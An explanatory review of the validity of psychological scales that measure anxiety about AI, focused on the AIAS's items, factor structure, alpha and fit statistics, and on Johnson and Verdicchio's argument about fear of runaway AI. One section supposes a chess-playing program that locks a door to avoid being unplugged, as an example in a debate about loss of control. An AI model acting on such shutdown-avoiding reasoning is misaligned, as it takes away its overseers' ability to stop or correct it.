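# Validity of psychological scales that measure anxiety about artificial intelligence

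## What is an AI anxiety scale, and what would make it valid?

An AI anxiety scale is a questionnaire that turns a person's unease about artificial intelligence (AI) into a number. Psychologists and information-systems researchers have published many such scales since 2019, and they use the scores to study questions such as why some students and employees avoid AI tools. Respondents read short statements, called items, and mark how far they agree with each. One item, quoted in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, is "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job." It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale (AIAS), which Wang and Wang published in 2019 and which is now the most widely used scale of its kind.

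The AIAS has 21 items, each rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The score is the sum of the ratings, so it ranges from 21 to 147. Eight items are about learning to use AI, six mainly about jobs and dependence on machines, four about misuse and loss of control, and three about human-like robots. Suppose a bookkeeper answers 2 to all the learning items, 6 to those on jobs and dependence, 5 to those on misuse and control, and 4 to those on robots. Her score is 16 + 36 + 20 + 12 = 84. A colleague who answers 6, 3, 3 and 2 in the same order also scores 48 + 18 + 12 + 6 = 84. Both scores are above the average of 69.6 that Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, report for 3,270 adults. But the bookkeeper is comfortable learning to use AI and worries about its effects, while her colleague is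 mostly anxious about learning to use it. The total doesn't show this difference, but separate scores for the four groups of items, called subscales, would.

A total of 84 also means different things on different versions of the scale. The nursing students in *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* answered on a five-point scale, from "not anxious at all" to "extremely anxious", so a total of 84 requires an average answer of 4 out of 5.

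### Anxiety, fear, worry, attitude and risk perception

The American Psychiatric Association's *What are Anxiety Disorders* distinguishes fear, a response to an immediate threat, from anxiety, which anticipates a future one and often involves muscle tension and avoidance. A passenger whose driverless taxi drifts toward oncoming traffic feels fear, and most of it goes away when the car stops. A translator whose shoulders tighten whenever her agency writes, and who leaves the message unopened until evening, is anxious even though nothing has happened to her yet. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* describes anxiety as more diffuse than fear and notes that it can lack a definite object.

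Worry is mostly thinking in words. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* follows the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and colleagues in defining it as a chain of unpleasant, hard-to-control thoughts and images through which a person tries to solve a problem with an uncertain outcome. For example, a father is worrying when he lies awake going through the degrees his daughter might take and, for each one, thinks of a machine that might do the job.

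An attitude is an overall judgement for or against something. A retired librarian who thinks AI makes writing worse, and would vote to keep it out of her old library, has a negative attitude toward AI but may not feel anxious about it. Risk perception is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An insurance analyst may put the chance of a serious AI-caused power failure this decade at one in ten without feeling anxious about it.

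These distinctions are less firm than the examples suggest. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* recounts that several theories in health psychology treat judgements of severity and likelihood as deliberate thinking, distinct from fear. Other researchers count feeling as part of risk perception itself. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak* describes one such model, alongside a better-known contrast between "risk as feelings" and "risk as analysis". The distinction between fear and anxiety is also in doubt. According to *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach*, patients and scientists use the two words inconsistently, and it remains unclear whether the two states differ in experience, behaviour or the brain.

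The item about someone's job uses the word "afraid" for a future event, which makes it an anxiety item on the psychiatrists' definition. Of the five people, the translator and the father will agree with it. The librarian may agree because she dislikes AI and the item is against AI. The analyst may agree because "I am afraid that" can also introduce an unwelcome forecast in English, as in "I am afraid it will rain". If he and the translator both answer 6, each answer adds six points, although he is estimating a probability and the translator is reporting a bad month. The German version in Hajek and colleagues' study uses *Ich habe Angst*, which lacks this second meaning, and has "could replace" where the English has "will replace". How much this matters in practice is an open question, but researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking respondents to think aloud while they answer.

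### Validity belongs to a use of the score

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, defines validity as how well theory and evidence back up what people conclude from the scores when they use a test for a given purpose, as Bandalos (2018) recounts in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the score, not to the questionnaire itself. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane turns this into a procedure of writing out the argument that leads from the answers to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then checking whether each step is plausible.

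The same scale may be valid for research on learning and invalid for policy. Suppose a company uses the AIAS to predict which employees will skip a voluntary course on AI tools. If high scorers stay away more often, the company has evidence for this use, which is close to how Wang and Wang first applied the scale, to motivation for learning. But if a ministry used the scores to measure the public's concern about advanced AI, the attendance data would not support that interpretation. Eight of the 21 items are about learning, including one about reading the manual, so anxiety about learning could raise a country's average even if its people were no more concerned about advanced AI.

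Health researchers tend to treat validity as a property of the instrument. In *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) put competing definitions to a vote over four rounds, in which 43 specialists in statistics, psychology, epidemiology and medicine took part. The resulting definition, which underlies the COSMIN guidelines for judging health questionnaires, is how far an instrument measures what it purports to measure. Bandalos remarks that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. COSMIN's wording suits a clinician who has to choose a questionnaire for a known purpose. For AI anxiety, the wording of the *Standards* seems safer, because scores from studies of students are so easily used to support statements about nations, and the phrase "a validated scale" leaves out what the scale is valid for.

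### Kinds of evidence

The two traditions agree much more on what to look for. Psychologists call what a scale should measure its construct, and evidence about content concerns how well the items match it. A scale of anxiety about AI in general fails if all its items are about jobs, because it misses people who dread surveillance. It also fails if its items measure something else as well, as when their vocabulary is so technical that the answers partly depend on schooling. Experts can judge the match by reading the items, and so can the kind of people who will answer them.

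Evidence about factor structure shows which items' scores rise and fall together. In an exploratory factor analysis, a program searches the correlations between items for clusters, called factors, without the researcher specifying the groups beforehand. The researcher decides how many factors to keep and what to call them, so a real cluster can be given the wrong name. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the groups first and then measures how closely they reproduce the correlations in the data.

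Several fit indices express that closeness. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how far the proposed grouping improves on a model in which no item has anything to do with any other, with 1 as the best value. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but charges more for complicated models. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the actual correlations and the ones the model implies. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the model's degrees of freedom:

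RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² is the total misfit, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of respondents. By a common convention, good values are about 0.95 or higher for the CFI and TLI, about 0.06 or lower for the RMSEA, and 0.08 or lower for the SRMR. Many researchers accept looser cutoffs of 0.90 for the CFI and TLI and 0.08 for the RMSEA.

Hajek and colleagues tested two models of the German AIAS. The first, with all 21 items in a single factor, had a χ² of 17,888.77 on 189 degrees of freedom. With 3,270 respondents, that gives an RMSEA of 0.169, which is very poor, and the CFI was only 0.666. The second, with four factors, clearly fit the answers better, with a χ² of 2,592.61 on 183 degrees of freedom, an RMSEA of 0.063 and a CFI of 0.955. Results are often less clear. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*,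 a study of music students, reports a CFI of 0.918, a TLI of 0.905 and an RMSEA of 0.076 for the same four factors. The study presents this as support for the model, which it is by the looser convention, but all three values miss the stricter cutoffs.

To check a scale's retest reliability, researchers give it to the same people again some weeks later. Those whose anxiety has not changed should get about the same score. Hajek and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not check this. Retest results can also be hard to interpret because researchers commonly treat anxiety about technology as a temporary state. A low correlation between the two sets of scores could therefore reflect measurement error or real changes in people's anxiety.

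Three other kinds of evidence compare scores with information from outside the questionnaire. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with other measures of the same construct, so two AI anxiety scales should rank people in much the same order. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of different things. If AI anxiety scores tracked a test of general nervousness almost perfectly, the words "artificial intelligence" in the items would be making little difference to people's answers. Criterion evidence compares the score with an outcome established separately. COSMIN's definition requires a "gold standard" for this comparison, but none exists for AI anxiety, so researchers have to use behaviour, such as the attendance list. The last requirement, measurement invariance, is evidence that a scale works the same way in two groups or at two times, so that a difference in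 scores reflects a difference in people's anxiety.

### Cronbach's alpha

The figure that nearly every paper on these scales reports is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, which is how strongly the items go together. When all items have the same spread, it depends on just two things, the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of them:

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

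If a scale has 21 items with an average correlation of 0.30, its alpha is (21 × 0.30) / (1 + 20 × 0.30) = 6.3 / 7 = 0.90. Hajek and colleagues follow a convention under which 0.90 is excellent, but a correlation of 0.30 is modest, since two items that correlate at that level share only 9 percent of their variance. With the same average correlation, three items would reach an alpha of only 0.56, and eight would reach 0.77. Much of the high alpha comes from the scale's length, because each new item adds one variance to the total score but a covariance with every existing item, and the covariances soon outnumber the variances.

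A scale can have an alpha of 0.90 even if it measures two unrelated things and a person's total score has no sensible meaning. Suppose ten items are about robots and eleven are about exams. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.63, and items on different topics do not correlate at all. Of the 210 possible pairs, 100 are on the same topic, so the average correlation is 100 × 0.63 / 210 = 0.30, which gives an alpha of 0.90 for 21 items.

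Real data show a milder form of the same problem. The German AIAS has an alpha of 0.97 for all 21 items together, even though those items fit a single factor badly. Among the nursing students, alpha was 0.923 for the total but only 0.473 for the eight learning items. Solving the formula for r gives an average correlation among those eight of about 0.10, against about 0.86 in Germany, where alpha for the same subscale was 0.98. (Both correlations are approximate, because published alphas usually allow the items to differ in spread.) The translation, the five-point format or the students themselves could explain the low correlation, but someone who read only the total alpha would not have noticed it. The German subscale's high alpha is also a concern, because items about learning to use an AI product, learning to use its functions and learning how it works are nearly the same question. Such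 repetition raises alpha without covering more of the construct.

In the second round of the COSMIN panel's work on defining internal consistency, 77 percent accepted a definition under which all the items measure the same construct. Some members objected that the statistic cannot show this, and in the next round 80 percent agreed on "the interrelatedness among the items" instead. As Mokkink and colleagues put it, alpha shows that a scale measures something consistently, but it does not show what the scale measures.

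Researchers nevertheless collect the easy kinds of evidence far more often than the hard ones. *Artificial Intelligence Attitude Measurement Instruments in Healthcare* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the COSMIN guidelines to 17 questionnaires from 30 studies. Factor structure and internal consistency were mostly satisfactory, but evidence on content, use across cultures and outside criteria was limited. The review covers attitudes in medical settings, so it is only indirect evidence about anxiety scales. The imbalance makes sense because one online survey is enough to assess factor structure and internal consistency, while the other kinds of evidence require interviews, data from a second country or records of what people did.

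### Three uses beyond the classroom

The missing kinds of evidence matter most for three uses of the scores. One is distinguishing calibrated concern from generalized fear. Calibrated concern fits the evidence about a harm and changes with it, while generalized fear extends to AI as a whole and depends little on evidence. A high score would have to mean something different for each, or the scale would need other items to separate them.

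Another use is to compare countries. Hajek and colleagues hope their German translation will make this easier, but the German items must work the same way as those in other languages, and the samples must be similar enough to compare.

The third is to inform policymakers about public concern over advanced AI. For that, the items would have to be about advanced AI and the respondents would have to resemble the public. Someone would also have to establish how much anxiety a given score represents, because the AIAS has no threshold above which anxiety counts as high.

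## What did the scales inherit from research on technophobia?

The AIAS derives from questionnaires about computers and robots. Lemay, Basnet and Doleck report in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* that Wang and Wang divided AI anxiety into computer anxiety and robot anxiety and discussed it in relation to technophobia. Technophobia is fear or avoidance of advanced technology. Researchers usually describe the fear as irrational, as Wang and Wang did.

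Technophobia was not a recognized diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, The Washington Times reported in 2004. According to the Cleveland Clinic, some clinicians do treat it like a specific phobia, meaning an irrational fear out of proportion to the actual danger. Survey researchers, however, classify respondents as technophobes without examining them, if their answers add up to more than a cut-off the researchers chose.

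### Computers

In 1987 Heinssen, Glass and Knight published the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale (CARS), which has 19 items, mostly about using computers and learning to use them. In *An Examination Of The Factor Structure Of The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale*, Havelka and Beasley gave a modified 20-item version to 331 business students. The average score was 42.1 on a range of 20 to 100, so these students were not very anxious. They worried most about destroying a large amount of information by hitting the wrong key.

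A factor analysis sorted most of the items into general anxiety about using computers, confidence in learning about them, and motivation to learn, but two items formed a separate group. One expresses dislike of working with machines "that are smarter than I am", and the other a fear of becoming dependent on computers and losing "some of my reasoning skills". The AIAS has almost the same item about reasoning skills, with AI in place of computers. Students with more than five years of computer experience had less general anxiety and more confidence, but they did not differ reliably on these two items. Havelka and Beasley suggest that the pair may reflect a negative attitude or unease toward computers more than anxiety about using them. Two items are too few to support a firm conclusion, but if these worries don't lessen with years of practice, they probably aren't about operating a computer.

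The psychologists Larry Rosen and Michelle Weil developed a broader concept. Hogan, in *Technophobia Amongst Older Adults in Ireland*, quotes the definition they published with Sears in 1992. It has three parts: anxiety about present or future dealings with computers; negative attitudes toward computers, "their operation or their societal impact"; and self-critical thoughts while using a computer or expecting to use one. A separate 20-item questionnaire measures each part. By this definition, a person who is happy using computers but thinks they are bad for society has one component of the phobia.

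When Hogan gave the three questionnaires to 160 members of retirement associations in the west of Ireland, alpha was 0.875 for anxiety and 0.825 for thoughts, but only 0.277 for attitudes. Hogan excluded the attitude scores from the remaining analysis and noted that other studies outside the United States had found the same problem. One possible reason is that opinions about how computers affect society don't form a single attitude. A retired printer might resent computers for eliminating jobs but welcome what they did for medicine.

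Rosen and Weil also surveyed about 3,400 first-year students at 38 universities in 23 countries. In 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Consumer Fear of New Technology Found* reported that about 30 percent of the American students and all of the Indonesian students were technophobic. Rosen described the condition to the newspaper as a phobia that at its worst causes sweaty palms, heart palpitations and headaches. An entire national sample is unlikely to have had such a disorder. The Indonesian students may have had little access to computers, or the cut-off may have meant something different in their language. Havelka and Beasley report that Rosen and Weil found that the items grouped into different factors in different countries, which gives some support to the second explanation.

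### Robots

Nomura, Suzuki, Kanda and Kato applied the idea to robots in 2006. They defined robot anxiety as anxiety or fear that keeps people from interacting with robots able to communicate in daily life, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* (2024). Their Robot Anxiety Scale has 11 items on robots' ability to communicate, their behavior and conversations with them.

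Nomura and colleagues measured attitudes with a separate questionnaire, the 14-item Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS). Some of its items are about meeting a robot, such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." Others are about robots' influence on society, including a prediction that robots will dominate it, and three are about robots with emotions. The AIAS combines items about handling the technology and items about its effects on society in one questionnaire with "anxiety" in its name.

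Researchers had gathered little evidence for most of these robot instruments. Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Instruments for measuring psychological dimensions in human-robot interaction*, found 34 articles on 27 questionnaires about social and domestic robots and judged them by the COSMIN guidelines. Developers had reported internal consistency for 26 of the questionnaires and factor structure for 24, but only four questionnaires earned a sufficient overall rating for content. Developers had published retest results for four and a test of measurement invariance for one, which compared Dutch boys and girls. Nobody had examined measurement error or responsiveness, which is how well a score reflects a real change in the person. The reviewers also rated content as insufficient when the developers had never checked it, so many of the low ratings reflect missing evidence, and the items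 themselves may be fine.

Vagnetti and colleagues rated the Robot Anxiety Scale as sufficient for content, factor structure and internal consistency, though its correlations with other measures were mixed. They rated the NARS as insufficient for content, factor structure and use across cultures, although they had very little good evidence on the last point. The Portuguese and Polish versions have 12 items in two groups, while the English version has 11 items in three groups that don't match the Japanese ones. *Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM)* (Spatola, 2023), which Nomura co-wrote, discusses the weaknesses of the NARS, especially across countries, and presents a 15-item replacement built from earlier scales. As with computers in Ireland, the robot questionnaire that included views about society did less well than the one about dealing with the machine.

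### Irrational fear and avoidance

The AI scales inherited two assumptions along with the items. One is that the fear is irrational. Some items include this assumption in their wording, such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me", which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM)* (2025). One of the three robot items in the AIAS is very similar. A care-home resident who is scared of humanoid robots because one knocked her over can agree that they scare her, but not that she doesn't know why. If she disagrees with the item for that reason, she gets a low score despite her fear.

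The other assumption is that the fear matters mainly because it keeps people away from the technology. Wang and Wang, as quoted by Lemay and colleagues, define AI anxiety as an "affective response of anxiety or fear that inhibits an individual from interacting with AI", which is very close to Nomura's definition for robots. Marketing researchers had the same concern from the seller's point of view. In *Reluctance to use technology-related products*, Sinkovics, Stöttinger and colleagues developed a technophobia scale with 1,503 respondents in seven countries.

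Both assumptions made sense for a fear of using a computer. A secretary in 1987 who believed that one wrong key would wipe out the company's files was nearly always mistaken, and she could learn this in an afternoon by pressing keys with someone patient beside her. If she avoided the computer, she never learned it, so her exaggerated fear persisted. She also fell behind colleagues who used the computer, so the fear harmed mainly her. A teacher or employer who measured such fear could put the result to use.

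Even then, the link with avoidance was weaker than the theory suggests. Among Hogan's respondents over 65, 52 percent of the women had moderate or high technophobia, compared with 36 percent of the men, but women and men were about equally likely to use computers. Computer users had more positive thoughts about computers than non-users did, but were no less anxious. The sample was small, with fewer than 30 men in the comparison. All respondents came from associations that ran computer courses, so the sample may have included few people who avoided computers altogether.

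The assumptions that fear of a technology is irrational and that using the technology reduces it may not hold for worries about what AI does to society. A translator who expects AI to halve her profession's income can't test that prediction by using a translation program for an afternoon. She may already use one every day because her clients' rates are only workable if she does, and she may become more worried as the program improves. Avoiding it would not protect her. Whether her worry is irrational depends on what happens to translators' earnings, which can't be determined from her answers on a seven-point scale. Someone who fears AI surveillance or an AI-assisted weapon is in a similar position, since those harms can reach people who have never used a chatbot.

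Wang and Wang's own result fits the avoidance assumption badly. According to Lemay and colleagues, Wang and Wang found a correlation of 0.19 between AI anxiety and the intention to learn about AI, and took this as a sign that anxiety can motivate people to some extent. The effect is small, under 4 percent of the variance, but it is in the opposite direction from what the definition implies. Not every research group kept the assumption. On the Fear of Autonomous Robots and AI measure, for instance, people simply rate how afraid they are.

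### Johnson and Verdicchio on runaway AI

The strongest case that the fear of AI getting out of control is confused came from outside psychology, in Johnson and Verdicchio's *AI Anxiety* (2017). They use the title phrase for this fear, which is much narrower than what the questionnaires cover. They have in mind the warnings of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a superintelligent system plans in secret and then attacks humanity. Johnson and Verdicchio trace the fear to three errors.

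Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and institutions that a program depends on. Wang and Wang later gave this name to one of the AIAS subscales. A program is only lines of code until people install it on machines, connect it to something and treat its output as meaningful. A trading program, for instance, matters only inside a stock exchange, where people trade company shares to make money. Johnson and Verdicchio think that Bostrom's scenario leaves out these people and institutions, which they liken to supposing that trading bots could keep a global exchange going after everyone had lost interest in profit.

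The second error is confusing two meanings of autonomy. In people, autonomy is the capacity to decide and act freely, and it is why we hold them responsible. Engineers use the word in a more modest sense, for example to describe a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by its own sensors. When non-experts hear that a machine is autonomous, they may imagine that it has a will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio find the same confusion in the work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who describes a chess-playing robot that kills to avoid being unplugged and robs banks to pay for more computing power. They argue that words such as "drive" and "self-protection" can't mean for a robot what they mean for an animal, and they ask who gave the robot the means to kill.

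The third error is to misunderstand how technology develops. Writers jump to superintelligence without working through the steps in between. At each step, people must decide what to fund, what to build and which tasks to hand over, so the nature of computing alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Johnson and Verdicchio still think that people should be anxious about those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. The promised benefits tempt these people to be negligent. They may release systems that are unpredictable or poorly bounded, and switching such a system off will become harder as society comes to depend on it. AI will probably also serve some groups' interests at the expense of others. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that "fear and trepidation are justified", provided that the fear has the right target.

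Lemay and colleagues report that their survey of 65 computer science students contradicts the idea that understanding what AI really is would make people less anxious. The survey is weak evidence on that question because they gave students the AIAS and a questionnaire on general optimism and reluctance about technology at a single point in time, without explaining anything to them. Johnson and Verdicchio did not promise that such an understanding would calm people, since a reader who accepted their whole argument could end up just as anxious about the companies.

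### Losing control without the confusion

A more serious objection can start from the chess robot. Suppose a program chooses whichever action its model predicts will lead to the most wins. The model predicts 50 more wins if the robot stays on and none if someone unplugs it. It also predicts that locking the door has a 90% chance of keeping out the person who would unplug it. Locking the door scores 0.9 × 50 = 45 and leaving it open scores 0, so the program locks it. The program has no fear of death and no free will, and "self-protection" is just a convenient name for the result of a multiplication. Its makers wanted it to play good chess but left something out of the formula.

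As for the knife, people gave the robot its hand, perhaps to move the pieces, and did not foresee its other uses. People are responsible for the outcome because they made decisions at every stage, but they may not have intended it. Johnson and Verdicchio come close to granting this. They accept that programmers may be unable to know a program's results in advance, mention that the Go program AlphaGo surprised its creators, and write that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control".

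Johnson and Verdicchio's argument does work against some versions of the fear. Omohundro's claim that the robot "will become a killer" doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The robot would need a model good enough to include plugs and doors, a body that could act on its plans, and owners who failed to notice. Whether real systems meet such conditions is an empirical question that has to be asked again for each new system. They are also right that talk of an inevitable takeover hides the people who could choose otherwise. But a person can accept both points, know that AI is code running in human institutions, and still fear that those institutions will lose control of it.

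## How well does the most widely used scale work?

In a 2019 article in *Interactive Learning Environments*, Wang and Wang described how they made the AIAS. They adapted 59 items from earlier questionnaires and papers and had eight people review them. Terzi (2020) reports in *An adaptation of artificial intelligence anxiety scale into Turkish* that they then dropped nine items as redundant. In an online survey, 301 people in Taiwan answered the remaining 50. About 65 percent were men, 39 percent were students and about 90 percent were 40 or younger.

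Borrowing items meant that other researchers had already tried out much of the wording, but worries new to AI were less likely to be included. None of the 21 final items mentions surveillance, false information or AI systems that decide who gets a loan. The item about misuse may capture some of these worries, but it can't show which one a person has. *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)*, a preprint introducing a newer scale, lists narrow samples among the faults of existing measures and describes worry about privacy as widespread among British adults.

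### From 50 items to 21

Wang and Wang sorted the 50 items with principal components analysis, which is related to exploratory factor analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much as possible of the differences between respondents, then another sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on until the researcher stops it. These sums are the components, and an item's loading is its correlation with a component. Raw components are usually hard to interpret, so researchers rotate them. Wang and Wang used varimax rotation to try to make each item load strongly on one component and weakly on the others, while keeping the components uncorrelated.

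Neither principal components analysis nor the assumption of uncorrelated components suits this subject very well. Principal components include each item's random error as well as what the items share, which somewhat inflates the loadings. There is also little reason to expect uncorrelated components, since people who fear that AI will take jobs often also fear that it will get out of control. Researchers who use this approach usually discard items that load on two components, so an item about losing one's job to a system that nobody can control would probably have been dropped, even though that fear is ordinary.

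Wang and Wang also used the same 301 people to choose the items and to test the finished scale. With 50 items to choose from, some will look good by chance, which makes the finished scale's alphas a little too high. But a later German survey by Hajek and colleagues found similar values. Alpha for the total scale was 0.97, compared with 0.964 in Taiwan, and each of the four subscale alphas differed by less than 0.03.

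### What the items ask and what their names suggest

The eight learning items are about anxiety over things like taking a class on AI development, reading a manual and being unable to keep up with advances. A typical one, quoted in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, is "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious." In English, all eight end with "makes me anxious", while the ten items on job replacement and sociotechnical blindness all begin with "I am afraid". People tend to answer similarly worded items in similar ways, so part of the gap between the learning items and the rest may come from the wording.

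Three of the six items in the job replacement subscale are about becoming dependent on AI, growing lazier and losing some of one's reasoning skills, rather than about replacement. In the German data, these three have lower loadings on the factor (0.79 to 0.85) than the three about machines replacing humans or taking their jobs (0.88 to 0.90), though all six loadings are high. A respondent who strongly agrees with the three items on dependence and strongly disagrees with the others would still average 4 out of 7 for "job replacement" without worrying about anyone's job.

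Johnson and Verdicchio use "sociotechnical blindness" to mean overlooking the people and institutions behind AI. The term fits the scale's sociotechnical blindness items badly. They cover misuse, various problems that AI might bring, AI that gets out of control and malfunctions, and AI that leads to autonomous robots. Someone who agrees that AI may be misused because she has a particular police force in mind is not overlooking people, and Johnson and Verdicchio would probably call her fear justified. The item on robot autonomy is closer to the confusion they had in mind. But to measure the blindness, researchers would have to ask respondents how they think AI systems work, and no item does that.

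The last subscale, AI configuration, measures whether people find human-like machines scary or intimidating. "Configuration" refers to the machine's human form.

Researchers who use the scale have misunderstood what its subscales measure. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* describes AI configuration as anxiety about operating, configuring and maintaining AI systems. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, another study of nursing students, describes it as concern about systems that fail or malfunction, which an item in a different subscale covers. It also describes sociotechnical blindness as an inability to understand how AI works inside. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a Jordanian study, lists "performance anxiety" and "interaction anxiety" as dimensions of the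 AIAS, which has neither. Its researchers had translated the scale more carefully than most, and had checked with five students that the Arabic items were clear.

These naming errors change what a finding means. Terzi gave the scale to 222 Turkish teachers, and sociotechnical blindness had the highest average of the four subscales, 3.95 out of 7. A reader who relied on the subscale's name would conclude that the teachers don't understand how AI depends on people, and might recommend training. The items support only the conclusion that the teachers worried more about misuse and malfunction than about learning to use AI, which averaged 1.98.

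### The original validity claims

The evidence for criterion validity in the 2019 article is a correlation of 0.864 between the total score and two overall questions on AI anxiety. Respondents answered those questions in the same survey, so they were in effect describing the same feeling twice. Their mood that day, or a habit of agreeing with statements, would have pushed both measures in the same direction. The correlation is better read as convergent evidence, which is still useful because it suggests that the total tracks how anxious about AI people consider themselves to be. It also suggests that someone who wants only a rough overall figure could ask the two questions instead of all 21.

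In the same survey of 301 people, the total score had a weak correlation of 0.19 with motivated learning behavior, roughly the effort a person is willing to put into learning new skills. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.30, so the link is probably real. How much it supports the scale depends on what theory predicted. Psychologists distinguish anxiety that motivates people from anxiety that holds them back. If AI anxiety may do either, a positive or a negative correlation would support the scale, and only a correlation near zero would count against it. The total could also hide two opposite effects. People who fear losing their jobs might study more, while people who fear learning to use AI might study less. The total would then correlate only weakly with learning behavior, even though each subscale had a clear correlation with it.

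Wang and Wang tested discriminant validity only by comparing the subscales with one another. This can show that fear of humanoid robots differs from fear of learning, but showing that AI anxiety differs from a generally anxious temperament, dislike of AI or computer anxiety would require a measure of each. Hajek and colleagues later added one such measure and found a correlation of 0.34 with anxiety symptoms.

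Wang and Wang acknowledged gaps in their evidence and asked for confirmatory factor analyses in new samples and for retest studies. The confirmatory analyses followed, but retest evidence has been slower to appear, and in 2025 Hajek and colleagues were still recommending that it be collected. Some later users of the scale have been less careful than Wang and Wang. The nursing study that misdescribes AI configuration cites the 2019 article as having established criterion, content, discriminant and convergent validity.

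### Structure in later samples

The scale's four-factor structure has held up reasonably well. Among the Turkish teachers, the four-factor model had a CFI of 0.94, a TLI of 0.93 and an RMSEA of 0.084. These values are close to the usual cutoffs, though the RMSEA slightly exceeds even the lenient one. A model with 21 items and four correlated factors has 183 degrees of freedom, as in the German study, but Terzi reports 178. The Turkish model must therefore have included five additional free relations, most likely between pairs of nearly identical items, which may have improved its fit.

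Alikhani, MiezaHosseini and Sarkeshikiyan (2026), in *Factorial Validity and Psychometric Properties of the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Questionnaire*, tested a Persian translation on 400 students in Qom, Iran. They report a CFI of 0.938 and an RMSEA of 0.05. The first figure is decent. The other doesn't agree with the rest of their results, since they also give a ratio of χ² to degrees of freedom of 3.062, which implies a higher value:

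RMSEA = √[(3.062 − 1) / 399] = 0.072

That is acceptable by the looser convention but not good. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* reported a CFI of 0.91, which meets the same convention, and a TLI of 0.89, which just misses it. The German CFI of 0.955 is the best of these results, and it comes from by far the largest and most varied sample.

In the German comparison, Hajek and colleagues reported only two models, one with four factors and one with a single factor. The single-factor model would fit badly even if the scale had only two factors, because the learning items correlate with one another at about 0.86 but, judging by the loadings and subscale correlations, at only about 0.5 with the items on misuse and loss of control. No single factor can reproduce both figures. The comparison therefore shows clearly that the learning items form a separate factor, but not whether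 the remaining 13 items need three factors. Adding a model that merges job replacement with sociotechnical blindness would have been a stricter test.

### Are job replacement and sociotechnical blindness two things?

In Germany, scores on the job replacement and sociotechnical blindness subscales correlate at 0.86. Random error in the two scores pulls that figure down, because noise in one has nothing to do with noise in the other. Psychologists can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Both alphas are 0.94:

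0.86 / √(0.94 × 0.94) = 0.86 / 0.94 = about 0.91

The same correction for the other pairs, and for Terzi's Turkish teachers, gives these figures:

| Pair of subscales | Hajek and colleagues, raw | Hajek and colleagues, corrected | Terzi, raw | Terzi, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job replacement and sociotechnical blindness | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Job replacement and AI configuration | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
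| Sociotechnical blindness and AI configuration | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Learning and job replacement | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Learning and AI configuration | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Learning and sociotechnical blindness | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The pattern is similar in both countries. The learning subscale is only moderately related to the other three, which are closely related to one another.

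A corrected correlation of 0.91 means that people's exact level of one fear would predict their level of the other with little error. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.90 are too high for two subscales to count as distinct, and stricter researchers use a cutoff of 0.85. Fornell and Larcker's convention requires each factor to explain more of the variance in its own items than it shares with the other factor. Based on the German loadings, job replacement explains about 74 percent of the variance in its items and sociotechnical blindness about 80 percent. The two factors share about 84 percent of their variance, the square of the unrounded corrected correlation, so they fail this test as well.

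The true overlap may be smaller than these figures imply. Every item in the AIAS is worded in the same direction, so a respondent who agrees or disagrees with everything gets similar scores on all four subscales. At least a tenth of the German respondents scored 21 or 22, which means that they chose "strongly disagree" for every item or all but one. Some of them must be unworried people. Others may have answered inattentively in a survey that took over half an hour, and the scale has no reversed items to help identify them. Both groups raise the correlations between subscales, and correcting for unreliability doesn't remove this effect.

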